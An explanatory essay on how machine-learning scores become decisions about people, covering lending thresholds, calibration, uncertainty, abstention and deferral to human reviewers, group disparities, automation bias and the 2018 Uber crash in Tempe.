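# Why decisions by machine-learning systems about people raise ethical questions, and why they are often reserved for humans

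## How a prediction becomes a decision about a person

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from past examples instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. Banks use it to choose borrowers, insurers to set prices, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and child protection agencies to judge which reports of abuse need a visit. Carmakers use it to control when a vehicle brakes. In each case, a computer's estimate leads to an act that can help or harm someone. The decision subject is the person the decision is about or puts at risk.

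People disagree about what those subject to a decision can fairly expect, and about whether some decisions should be left to humans no matter how well the software performs. Both disagreements are easier to follow if we distinguish predicting what a person will do from deciding what to do about them.

### From past records to a score

Suppose a bank wants to automate its small loans and has records of past borrowers, the *training data*. Each record shows what the bank knew when the person applied (income, length of residence, existing debts) and whether they later repaid or defaulted. The facts known at the time of application are the *features*, and the outcome the bank wants to predict is the *target*.

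A learning algorithm uses the training data to find a formula that turns features into a number close to the outcome. In least squares, an old method, the algorithm represents a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, then adjusts the formula to minimize the sum of the squared differences between its numbers and the outcomes. The finished formula is the *model*. It turns a new applicant's features into a *score*, in this case an estimated probability of default. Suppose her score is 0.12.

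Scores are older than machine learning. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of the body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A clinic that treats everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes has added a *threshold*, the score at which the decision changes.

The bank also needs a threshold, the chance of default above which it refuses a loan. The prediction that an applicant has a 12% chance of default can be factually right or wrong, but refusing her is an act, and the prediction doesn't lead to it until someone has chosen the threshold.

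### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that the bank gains an amount G on a loan that the borrower repays and loses an amount L on a default. If it refuses, it gains and loses nothing. Write p for the probability of default. The average result of lending to people with that probability is

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Lending beats refusing when this is above zero, that is, when (1 − p) × G is larger than p × L. Rearranged, the bank should lend when

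p < G / (G + L).

With G = 1,000 and L = 9,000, the limit is 1,000 / 10,000, or 0.10. Our applicant's probability of default is 0.12, which is over the limit. The bank would lose 200 on average by lending to people like her (880 in expected gains against 1,080 in expected losses), so it refuses. Suppose a second bank is better at recovering bad debts and loses only 4,000 on a default. Its limit is 0.20, so it lends to her and expects to gain 400. Her income, debts and probability of default are the same at both banks, but they make different decisions because they lose different amounts when a borrower defaults.

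Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this standard rule for any choice between two classes where one kind of error is worse than the other, and showed that it can be rational to act as if the less likely possibility were true. In Elkan's example, a bank blocks a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. Similarly, the first bank turns our applicant away even though its own model estimates an 88% chance that she will repay.

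Someone has to decide what each kind of error costs, even if only by accepting the software's default threshold. In scikit-learn, a widely used software library, that default is a probability of 0.5, according to its guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*. This threshold is optimal only if both errors cost the same, and a bank that kept it would lend to people with a 40% chance of not repaying. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead gives a credit example in which every customer has a separate threshold, because the costs of the two errors vary between customers, so two applicants with the same score can get opposite decisions.

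Both costs in the formula, G and L, are the bank's. Published methods also count only the lender's costs. In the credit example in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025), the cost of wrongly refusing a customer is the lender's lost profit, adjusted for what the lender can expect from lending the money to somebody else. The refused customer may lose a car and with it a job, but the calculation leaves out those losses.

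This omission can change the decision. If a loan the applicant repays is worth 1,000 to her as well, and we add this to G, the first bank's limit rises from 0.10 to 2,000 / 11,000, or about 0.18, and she gets the loan. A benefit to her of 230 would be enough. A default would hurt her too, and counting that harm would lower the limit again. The bank can reply that it has no duty to lend at an expected loss, which is a respectable position for a private lender with competitors. But that is a claim about what the bank owes her, and we can't settle it with arithmetic.

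### How much a score tells us about one person

The bank can make two kinds of mistake. The model is meant to predict default, so statisticians call default the "positive" outcome, even though it is unwelcome. A *false positive* is an applicant whom the bank refuses but who would have repaid. A *false negative* is a borrower whom the bank accepts but who then defaults.

| | She would repay | She would default |
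|---|---|---|
| The bank lends | correct; bank gains G | false negative; bank loses L |
| The bank refuses | false positive; bank forgoes G | correct; bank avoids losing L |

In hiring, the labels are usually reversed because the positive outcome is a good employee, so a wrongly rejected candidate is a false negative. *Classification* warns that this reversal often causes confusion.

With a stricter limit, the bank has fewer defaults but refuses more people who would have repaid. A looser limit has the opposite effect. The bank's books show every default, but they don't show which refused applicants would have repaid.

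Two more terms describe how far to trust a score. A model's *confidence* is the probability it assigns to the answer it rates most likely. For our applicant, that answer is "will repay" and the confidence is 0.88. *Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 12% of the applicants who score 0.12 default.

Calibration is a property of groups. *Classification* stresses that it does not show what will happen to a particular person with a given score, and that it can fail within a subgroup while holding overall. Of 100 applicants with a score of 0.12, about 12 would default and 88 would repay, but the bank cannot tell which. If it refuses them all, it saves 20,000 on average and turns away about 88 people who would have repaid.

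If 5% of all applicants default, a model that gives everyone a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding who should get a loan. So researchers also measure how well scores rank people, by calculating how often a randomly chosen future defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen future repayer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, an earlier chapter of the same textbook, puts typical models in practical use between 0.7 and 0.8. That is better than guessing and can be worth a lot of money to the institution, but the chapter describes it as "cold comfort" to a family that loses a child because of a mistaken prediction of abuse.

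### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a complication

The score is 0.12, rather than something close to 0 or 1, partly because her future is open. She may fall ill or lose her job next year, and no record the bank could buy today would settle whether she will. The bank may also know too little, perhaps because it has seen few borrowers like her. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric*, from the Latin for dice, and the second *epistemic*, from the Greek for knowledge. On the usual account, which *Machine Learning* (2025) sets out, more data would reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The distinction can help the bank decide whether to wait for more information, which is worthwhile only if the information would reduce its uncertainty.

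Whether extra data reduce uncertainty depends on where they come from, so the usual account is too simple. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a constructed case in which all the training data come from one region, and an unknown fact determines outcomes only in another. No amount of data from the first region reduces the uncertainty about the second, but a single observation from the second removes it.

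Suppose a bank has only ever lent to salaried employees, and a self-employed translator applies. Another million records of employees may barely help the bank predict whether she will repay, whereas some records of loans to self-employed people would help a good deal. If the bank refuses whenever it is unsure, it never collects those records and remains unsure about people like her. The bank's engineers may not notice this uncertainty. Engineers commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much they disagree, but Young shows that under some forms of training this disagreement shrinks to zero while the uncertainty remains.

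How much uncertainty is too much depends on what the prediction will be used for. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) proposes measuring uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker should still expect after choosing the best available act. Suppose we apply this to our applicant and count a loss only when the bank turns out to have chosen wrongly. The first bank's best act is to refuse, with an expected loss of 0.88 × 1,000 = 880. The second bank's best act is to lend, with an expected loss of 0.12 × 4,000 = 480. The same forecast therefore leaves the first bank with nearly twice as much uncertainty as the second. The first bank should pay at most 880 to find out for certain whether the applicant would repay, but that figure also leaves out her own stake in the answer.

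### Where value judgements enter

Building a model involves at least four value judgements. The clearest is how serious each of the two errors is. Others are what the model should predict, which data are relevant, and what happens when the system does not decide.

An institution usually cannot measure its actual goal, so it picks something measurable as the model's target. Passi and Barocas found that this choice involves judgement and negotiation, in an ethnographic study of data science work summarised in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026). *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer who counts punctual workers as good workers. Poorer people often live further from work and depend on unreliable transport, so the model will give them lower scores even if they do the job better than others. Police forces that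 want to predict crime use arrests, which also reflect where officers patrol and whom they choose to arrest.

In the best-known case, from American health care, Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that selected patients for a programme of extra care. Its developers had designed it to predict health costs, apparently as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the software underestimated how much they would benefit from the programme. Most people blame a badly chosen target. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* also raises the uncomfortable possibility that the health system's real aim was to save money, in which case the target suited the aim very well and we should object to the aim itself.

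Having to name a target does have an advantage, since other people can then see it and argue with it. Committees that write rules by hand can leave their aims unclear. Johnson and Zhang, whose work the same chapter reports, found that US housing authorities gave veterans priority over households heavily burdened by rent, and that the reasons were hard to reconstruct afterwards.

**The data.** An insurer that knows only the model and colour of a car will charge a careful owner of a red sports car for the accidents of other people who bought one. She may complain that the insurer has not treated her as an individual, but she needs it to compare her with other drivers on something more relevant, such as driving skill. The device that records her driving is expensive and intrusive. Somebody has to decide how much intrusion the extra accuracy justifies, and the insurer and the driver may disagree.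 Some facts seem wrong to hold against a person even though they are predictive. Many US states, for example, limit how far car insurers may count a death in the family. In other cases, the form has no place for the fact that matters. In one American system for allocating home care, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee.

**The fallback** is what a system does instead of deciding: wait, ask for more data, hand the case to a human, or apply a default. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the rules that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes for lenders, a lender that lacks information the applicant could provide may either refuse her application as incomplete or write to her, list what is missing and give her reasonable time to send it. Refusing puts the burden of the missing information mostly on the applicant, while writing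 to her shares it between her and the lender. Designers face the same choice when they build software that abstains when its confidence is low.

### Why people are different from photographs

A program that sorts holiday photographs has the same parts: features, training data, a score and a threshold. Few people worry much about its ethics. If it files a photograph of a dog under "cats", the owner can move it, and the mistake doesn't affect the dog.

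The most obvious difference is in the stakes, although these vary a great deal among decisions about people. Banks also run models that flag suspicious card payments, and *When is automated decision making legitimate?* regards these as fairly harmless, because US law caps a customer's liability for fraud at $50 under certain conditions and the bank bears most of the cost of mistakes. Refusing someone a mortgage or taking a child into care is much more serious.

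People can also ask why a decision went against them. A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules, the lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The Bureau's commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, though the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Bureau interpreted this duty as applying even when a model is too complex to explain. It withdrew the circulars in May 2025, but the duty remains in the statute, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports.

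Such a notice might list the applicant's length of residence and existing debts. It would not include the bank's loss of 9,000 on a default, since that is not a factor scored in her file. Yet the bank would have approved her loan on the same file if that loss had been 4,000.

A loan applicant whom one bank refuses can try another. A person refused by a welfare office, or a family under investigation by a child protection agency, usually has no other office to try. This is one reason the law demands a rational basis for government decisions but often tolerates poor reasoning from private firms. Still, being able to try another lender helps little if every lender buys the same model.

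Lastly, predictions about people can change the outcomes they predict, whereas labeling a photograph of a dog doesn't change what it shows. A college that flags a student as likely to drop out may then help her to stay, and a bank that charges a borrower a higher rate because it rates him as risky makes the loan harder to repay.

So even an accurate score leaves most of the moral questions unanswered. Someone still has to decide when software may apply a threshold and act on its own, what it should do when the prediction is uncertain or there is no time to consult a human, and whether the person affected gains anything from having a human decide.

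## What software can do when it is unsure

When software that scores people has low confidence in a case, it can *abstain* (give no decision) and hand the case over to a human, which technical papers call *deferral*. The software then handles the easy cases and people spend their time on the hard ones. Whether this leads to fewer mistakes depends on how good the people are at the hard cases, and on whether the low-confidence cases are in fact the hard ones.

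### When to hand over a case

Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the best rule for a program that may reject a case instead of classifying it. In its simplest form, a wrong decision costs 1 and a hand-over costs d, which covers the reviewer's time, the delay and the reviewer's own mistakes. If the software decides a case with confidence c, it will be wrong with probability 1 − c, so the expected cost of letting it decide is 1 − c. It should decide when this is no more than d, that is, when

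c ≥ 1 − d.

If handing a case to a person is one-fifth as bad as making an error (d = 0.2), the software should decide only when its confidence is at least 0.8. In a yes-or-no decision, its confidence in the likelier answer can't fall below 0.5. So if a hand-over is more than half as bad as an error, the software should decide every case, even when its confidence is barely above 0.5.

This version treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but the bank in the last section lost 9,000 on a default and only 1,000 when it refused someone who would have repaid. Suppose the bank can pay 300 for a review that always gives the right answer. Compared with the right decision, lending to an applicant with a probability p of default loses the bank 9,000 × p on average, and refusing her loses it 1,000 × (1 − p). The review is worth buying when both amounts are above 300, which is when p is between about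 0.03 and 0.70. Our applicant's score of 0.12 is in that range, so the bank should send her file to a reviewer. A rule based only on confidence would have skipped the review, because the 0.88 confidence that she will repay is above 0.8.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies rules of this kind, which have two thresholds. The software decides cases that score below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and people review the rest. If the only aim is to get as many cases right as possible, people should review the cases with scores closest to 0.5. But for the bank, a review is worth most at a score of 0.10, where lending and refusing would each lose it 900.

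### A worked example with 1,000 claims

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claims and well-calibrated software. The software's confidence is 0.95 for 700 claims, 0.75 for 200 and 0.55 for 100. If the software decides them all, the office should expect 700 × 0.05 = 35 errors on the easiest claims, 200 × 0.25 = 50 on the middle group and 100 × 0.45 = 45 on the hardest, or 130 in total.

Now the office hands over every claim with a confidence below 0.8. *Coverage*, the share of cases that the software decides, falls from 100% to 70%. *Selective risk*, the error rate among the cases it decides, falls from 13% to 5%. These are the standard measures of such a system. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the usual goal as minimizing selective risk while keeping enough coverage.

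The office could now truthfully announce that its software is right 95% of the time, but 300 claimants still need a decision. The software would have made 95 errors on their claims, so handing these claims to reviewers reduces errors only if the reviewers make fewer than 95. They would have to decide more than 205 of the 300 claims (68.3%) correctly.

Suppose that they are right 70% of the time.

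| The software hands over | Coverage | Selective risk | Software errors | Reviewer errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100% | 13% | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| the 100 hardest claims | 90% | 9.4% | 85 | 30 | 115 |
| all 300 claims below 0.8 | 70% | 5% | 35 | 90 | 125 |

Handing over only the 100 hardest claims gives the fewest errors, although its selective risk is nearly twice that of the stricter policy. The stricter policy also hands over the 200 claims with a confidence of 0.75. The software gets 75% of those right and the reviewers get 70% right, so handing them over adds 10 errors. Chow's rule leads to the same choice if we set d correctly. Because reviewers are wrong 30% of the time, d should be at least 0.3, which puts the threshold no higher than 0.7.

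Some offices will choose their threshold without setting d, the penalty for a hand-over. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses two alternatives. An office can cap the selective risk and let the software decide as many cases as the cap allows, or it can set a minimum coverage and make the selective risk as low as possible. Either target is easier to explain to a minister than a value for d. But an office that promised a selective risk of at most 5% would hand over all 300 claims and make 10 more errors than necessary, because the cap covers only the cases the software decides, while claimants are also affected by the reviewers' errors.

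### Rules that learn when people do better

In the example, the reviewers were equally accurate on all 300 claims. Suppose instead that they get 80% of the 200 middling claims right but only 50% of the 100 hardest, which still averages 70%. Handing over all 300 again gives 125 errors. Handing over only the 100 hardest now gives 135, which is worse than having no reviewers at all. The best policy is to hand over the 200 middling claims and let the software decide the hardest, which gives 120 errors. The software is least confident about the hardest claims, but it still gets 55% of them right, compared with 50% for the reviewers.

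No threshold on confidence can produce that policy. The system also needs an estimate of how well people do on each sort of case, and engineers can train it to make one if they have records of people's past decisions alongside the correct answers. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) credits Madras and colleagues with presenting such hand-overs in 2018 as a way to make people and software together more accurate and fairer. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag developed a method for training the predictor and the hand-over rule jointly. The field has been called *learning to defer* ever since.

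If all errors are equally bad, software should ideally hand a case to a human when the probability that the human will be right about it is greater than the model's confidence in its best answer. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) set out this rule in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* and prove that it is hard to follow in just the situation where a human seems most useful.

People can outperform even a perfect statistical model if they have information that the model lacks. A doctor may have cared for a patient for years, and a loan officer may have heard that a local factory is about to close. Suppose two applicants have identical files, but the officer knows that only one of them works at the factory. The hand-over rule uses only the files, so it must send her both applicants or neither. It can use past records to estimate how often she is right about people with files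 like these, but it can't identify the cases in which she knows something extra. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that the rule needs finer and finer estimates as the human's expertise grows, and that no rule can reach the ideal when that expertise rests on facts outside the data.

Averages can still be useful. If the officer is much better on average than the software at judging self-employed applicants, the bank gains by sending them to her. But it would gain more if she could look through the files and pick her own cases, an option these methods leave out.

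### When confidence is high and wrong

The arithmetic so far has assumed that the software's confidence is calibrated. Suppose that 100 of the 700 "easy" claims come from people in a new kind of employment, and that the software gives these claims a confidence of 0.95 but is right about only 60% of them. It makes 30 errors on the 600 familiar claims and 40 on the 100 unfamiliar ones, for a total of 70 instead of the expected 35. The office doesn't send any of the unfamiliar claims to a reviewer because their confidence is above the threshold of 0.8, and raising the threshold to 0.9 wouldn't catch any of them.

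*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer, which worked better in a test on satellite-type images of land. Separate thresholds help if an office knows which answers its software overrates, but they don't help much with claimants of a kind the office has never seen.

According to Doku, raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy among the decided cases if, and only if, there is no band of confidence in which the software is more accurate than it is above that band. He tested this condition on film ratings, online shopping and the triage of hospital patients. When the uncertainty came from missing data, as with a new customer who has no history, abstaining on the least certain cases improved accuracy almost steadily in all three areas.

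Some measures of confidence can fail when the world has changed since the data were collected. Doku trained a system on older film ratings, tested it on later ones, and used the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. Requiring more ratings before the system made a prediction lowered accuracy as often as abstaining at random did. The system would be confident about a viewer with hundreds of old ratings even if her tastes had since changed. Measuring the disagreement between several models, or giving weight to recent data, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

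The same could happen to a bank with thousands of records of restaurant workers from before a recession. Doku recommends testing a threshold on data that engineers held back from training. This is sensible, but held-back data from before the recession wouldn't reveal the problem either. He also tried an alternative, training a second model to recognise exceptional cases. On the ranking measure from the last section, where guessing scores 0.5, that model scored 0.71 on its training data and about 0.62 on new data.

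Engineers can improve calibration. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, conclude from a review of research that the confidence medical language models report carries little information about whether their answers are right. Errors get too little scrutiny when that confidence is too high, and doctors are sent cases that didn't need them when it is too low. Tang and Chen trained a model to assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing its answer as text. One measure of the mismatch between confidence and correctness fell by a factor of 9 to 126 in three of four types of task, with about the same accuracy. They caution that this doesn't show the model is ready for clinics.

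*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports even closer calibration for a commercial model of the same general type. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 2.0 percentage points on questions that a benchmark's organisers had kept secret, some on subjects missing from the public part of the test. Software is therefore not bound to be overconfident about anything unfamiliar. But these were benchmark questions, not decisions about people, and even with an average gap of two points, the gap for a small group of claimants could still be forty.

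### Some groups gain less from abstention

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that letting a model abstain when it is unsure often widens the gap in accuracy between groups, even though abstention seems a natural way to withhold the worst errors about the group it misjudges most. They trained models on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text. On all five, average accuracy improved as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy usually improved less than the others and sometimes became less accurate.

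When software judging whether one sentence follows from another decided half the cases instead of all of them, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group. In a task about hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-off group fell as the software decided fewer cases.

Abstaining when confidence is low can make a model less accurate for one group even as its average accuracy rises. Suppose a model decides the cases of 100 people in one group and gets 60 right. It gives high confidence to 20 of its 60 correct answers and to 30 of its 40 errors. If it abstains whenever its confidence is low, it decides 50 cases and gets 30 of them wrong, so its accuracy for this group drops from 60% to 40%. The published average can still go up if, for everyone else, the model's low-confidence answers were wrong more often than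 its high-confidence ones.

Models develop this pattern when they rely on a clue that works for most people. One of the five tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It will then be wrong, possibly with confidence, about patients who have the fluid but no tube. Some of those patients have not yet been diagnosed or treated, so they have the most to gain from a correct answer or a hand-over.

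Jones and colleagues compared the models' abstentions with an imaginary system that made the same numbers of correct and incorrect decisions as the models but spread them evenly across groups. The real models did considerably worse for the group on which they were least accurate. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstention improved the results for each group. This training requires knowing which group each person in the training data belongs to, information that an employer or lender may not have or may not be allowed to collect.

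Each group in these experiments combined a correct answer with a misleading clue, such as "has fluid, has no tube". Some groups involved gender or religion, but none consisted of loan applicants or benefit claimants. The mechanism doesn't depend on the subject matter, so an office has good reason to measure coverage and selective risk for each group it serves, though it may not find the same gaps.

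Software can also hand over some kinds of cases more often than others. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three published hand-over methods on chest X-rays, where one of the two possible answers applied to only about 3% of the training images. They set the methods to hand over about 10% of all cases, but the methods handed over 38% to 48% of cases in the rare class. A hospital may want this if people are better than the software at spotting rare conditions. In a benefits office, the same pattern would mean that people in unusual circumstances wait for a reviewer four or five times as often as claimants in general.

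### How a hand-over affects the reviewer

In the worked example, the reviewers were right 70% of the time, whichever claims they received and whatever the software told them about those claims. Researchers commonly make the same assumption when they simulate hand-overs, and Muric and Minton even assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Two experiments suggest that handing a claim over to people can change how well they decide.

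Pesenti and colleagues then studied the effect of giving people mostly one kind of case, as software might when it hands cases over. They asked volunteers to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", and analysed the answers of 226 people. Some saw equal numbers of each kind, while others saw sets that were 90% smooth or 90% non-smooth. The volunteers didn't learn which of their answers were right.

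Volunteers did worse on whichever kind of galaxy made up most of their queue. They classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when the two kinds were balanced, but only 62% when nine in ten images were smooth. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the volunteers began to doubt their repeated answers and switched, as students do after ticking the same answer many times in a row on a multiple-choice exam. In the unbalanced queues, the volunteers' switches were more often wrong after a long run of identical answers.

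Judging galaxies is very different from judging benefit claims, and the volunteers weren't experts. The overall differences in accuracy between the three groups weren't statistically significant, and the result depended on which kind of galaxy people were judging. It also points in the opposite direction from older research on airport security and cancer screening, where trained staff tend to miss rare targets. We therefore can't predict whether a reviewer who sees mostly honest claims would reject too many of them or overlook the occasional fraud. But both lines of research give us reason to doubt that reviewers' accuracy stays the same whatever the software sends them.

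The second experiment is closer to real decisions about people. For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states who regularly treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), each with its own standard treatment, and a patient may have several of them or none. The researchers prepared 45 written cases based on real patients and had at least four physicians review each patient's record to establish the causes.

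Each clinician treated nine of these patients on paper, the first three without software. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw a model's score for every possible cause, including scores that were badly wrong. The other half saw the model's good scores, but in place of the bad ones they read that the model "defers to you". Beforehand, they had to confirm that this message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

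These are the results for the causes on which the model was mostly wrong:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Model abstains | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong scores clearly made the clinicians' decisions worse, and abstention partly corrected this. When the software abstained, the clinicians stopped giving the extra unneeded treatments. But they still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they had no software, a statistically significant difference. Jabbour and colleagues report a similar pattern for diagnoses, and note that missing a treatment may be more dangerous in this condition than giving an unnecessary one.

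Some clinicians may have taken the missing score as a hint that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that a missing score didn't imply this. Or the scores they did see may have drawn their attention to the other causes. Experience with decision software might help. Among clinicians who had used it at work, the share of missed treatments barely changed (35% without software and 37% with abstention), whereas among the others it rose from 30% to 43%. The researchers didn't test that comparison for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

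The clinicians judged the cases in an online survey rather than treating real patients. They all did the cases without software first, so tiredness or some other effect of the order may account for part of the difference. The experiment also favored abstention, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, and about nine in ten of the hidden scores were wrong. Ordinary software has to estimate which of its answers are wrong, so it will hide more correct ones.

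A change of this size would matter to the benefits office. With reviewers who are right 70% of the time, handing over 300 claims reduced total errors from 130 to 125. If the message "the software could not decide" lowered the reviewers' accuracy to 65%, they would make 105 errors instead of 90. The total would rise to 140, and the office would make fewer errors by letting the software decide every claim. The office therefore needs to measure its reviewers' accuracy on real hand-overs, with the message on the screen. The section on human reviewers discusses problems with the opposite arrangement, in which reviewers see the machine's answer and may defer to it.

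### Waiting is also a decision

When software abstains, the person still faces consequences. If it hands a claim for housing benefit to a human, the claim is marked as pending and the claimant receives no money, though her rent is still due. While she waits, she is in the same position as a claimant the office has refused, except that she may have no decision to appeal against.

The office's records probably won't show this as a harm. Selective risk excludes her case because the software hasn't decided it. Muric and Minton measure the burden of hand-overs by the number of cases reviewers must handle, and don't count the wait. Their main measure of success is the number of true positives that the software and reviewers find together, so wrongly flagging someone doesn't reduce it, although they track such errors separately. Jones and colleagues describe abstention as a method for situations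 where abstentions are "manageable". They often are for the institution, but a claimant without savings may not be able to wait.

Chow's rule can account for the wait, because d is supposed to include every drawback of handing a claim over. Suppose the reviewers now make mistakes in only 10% of cases, which adds 0.10 to d, and their time adds another 0.05. With d = 0.15, the threshold is 0.85, and the office hands over all 300 of the less certain claims. If the wait also does the average claimant 15% as much harm as a wrong decision, d rises to 0.30, the threshold falls to 0.70, and the office should hand over only the 100 hardest claims. The other 200 people get an answer at once. The software makes 50 mistakes on their claims where the reviewers would have made 20. Those 30 extra mistakes are a serious harm, but on these assumptions they are slightly outweighed by the wait for all 200 people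 and the reviewers' time.

Someone who thinks a wrong refusal is far worse than a month's delay can reject the 15% figure and will get a different answer. That view is reasonable when appeals are slow and many claimants give up. The claimant may share it if she knows her circumstances are unusual and a person is more likely to understand them. But the office still has to compare the two harms. If it calls the hand-over neutral and leaves the wait out of the calculation, it is assuming that waiting does no harm.

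The software can also use a different default while a case awaits review. It could pay a benefit provisionally and ask for the money back if the reviewer rejects the claim. This moves much of the risk from the claimant to the benefits office, though it leaves some claimants with a debt. A bank can block a doubtful card payment until the customer answers a text message, or let it through and investigate afterwards. The best default depends partly on which mistake is easier to undo and how long the case can wait. For example, a vehicle that calls remote staff for help has to do something safe until they respond.

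The length of the wait also depends on the threshold. Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims like these every working day and its reviewers can deal with 100. If the software hands over 100 a day, the reviewers keep up. If it hands over 300, the backlog grows by 200 a day. After ten working days, 2,000 people are waiting, and someone who joins the queue then will wait 20 working days for a decision. A fixed value of d doesn't account for this, because each hand-over delays everyone behind it. Muric and Minton's method avoids the backlog by limiting reviews to what the staff can handle, but the office then has to let the software decide cases that a larger staff would have reviewed.

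## Machines that have to act at once

When software declines to decide a benefit claim, the claim waits for a reviewer, but a moving machine has no option that leaves things as they are. A car at 45 miles per hour covers 20 metres every second, whether or not its software has identified what is ahead. It can brake, swerve or hold its course, and if there is a person ahead, it will hit them if it holds its course.

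Stopping distance also limits how long a car can wait before acting. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs v² / (2a) to stop. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, that is about 9 metres from 25 mph, 29 metres from 45 mph and 60 metres from 65 mph. Each second before the brakes come on adds 11, 20 or 29 metres, respectively. Once the distance left is shorter than the stopping distance, braking can make the crash less severe but can't prevent it.

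### Whether there is a harmless pause

Office software can face the same problem. Suppose a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it. If the software that ranks them abstains and nobody else chooses, the bed stays empty, which is worse for one patient and no better for the other. Similarly, a grant scheme might close at midnight and give nothing to any application still pending. Some robots, however, can stop at almost any moment. A warehouse robot that halts when someone steps in front of it delays a parcel.

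So it matters whether the system has a *harmless pause*, a state it can reach in time and hold until help arrives, without much harm to anyone. Whether one exists can change for the same vehicle from one road to the next. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and slow gently to a stop, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front sensor might halt at once. Halting at once in the fast lane of a highway could be deadly.

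A machine that can't pause without causing harm now may have been able to earlier. Somebody chose how fast the car drives, on which roads and in what weather, and those choices largely determine how many seconds are left when something goes wrong.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, the car was travelling at about 45 mph, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the software did. The distances below are calculated from the speeds the car recorded.

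| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 102 m | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | 82 m | vehicle | standing still, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 m | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | bicycle | standing still, then along the next lane |
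| 1.5 | 28 m | unknown | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The first label came from radar and the later ones from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The NTSB's narrative gives the first label as "other", but its table gives "vehicle". The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, which Uber's design did not account for.

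The software used the labels to predict where objects would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated an object labelled "other" as standing still, and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. The software could also use an object's earlier positions, and hers would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane. But it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. So while she walked across the road, the software alternated between predicting that she would stay where she was and predicting that she would travel alongside the car.

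The NTSB gives no scores, so we can't tell whether the software assigned each label a confidence of 0.51 or 0.99. We can tell only that the label kept changing and that each change erased the record of her movement. The software's forecast of the danger depended on the label, but it didn't need to. Someone driving who couldn't tell whether the shape ahead was a cyclist or a pedestrian could still see it coming into the driver's lane, and would have reason to slow down.

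The car had time to stop. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly it could build up. Within both limits, stopping from 45 mph takes about 42 metres. When the software first applied the label "bicycle", the car had about 50 metres in which to stop.

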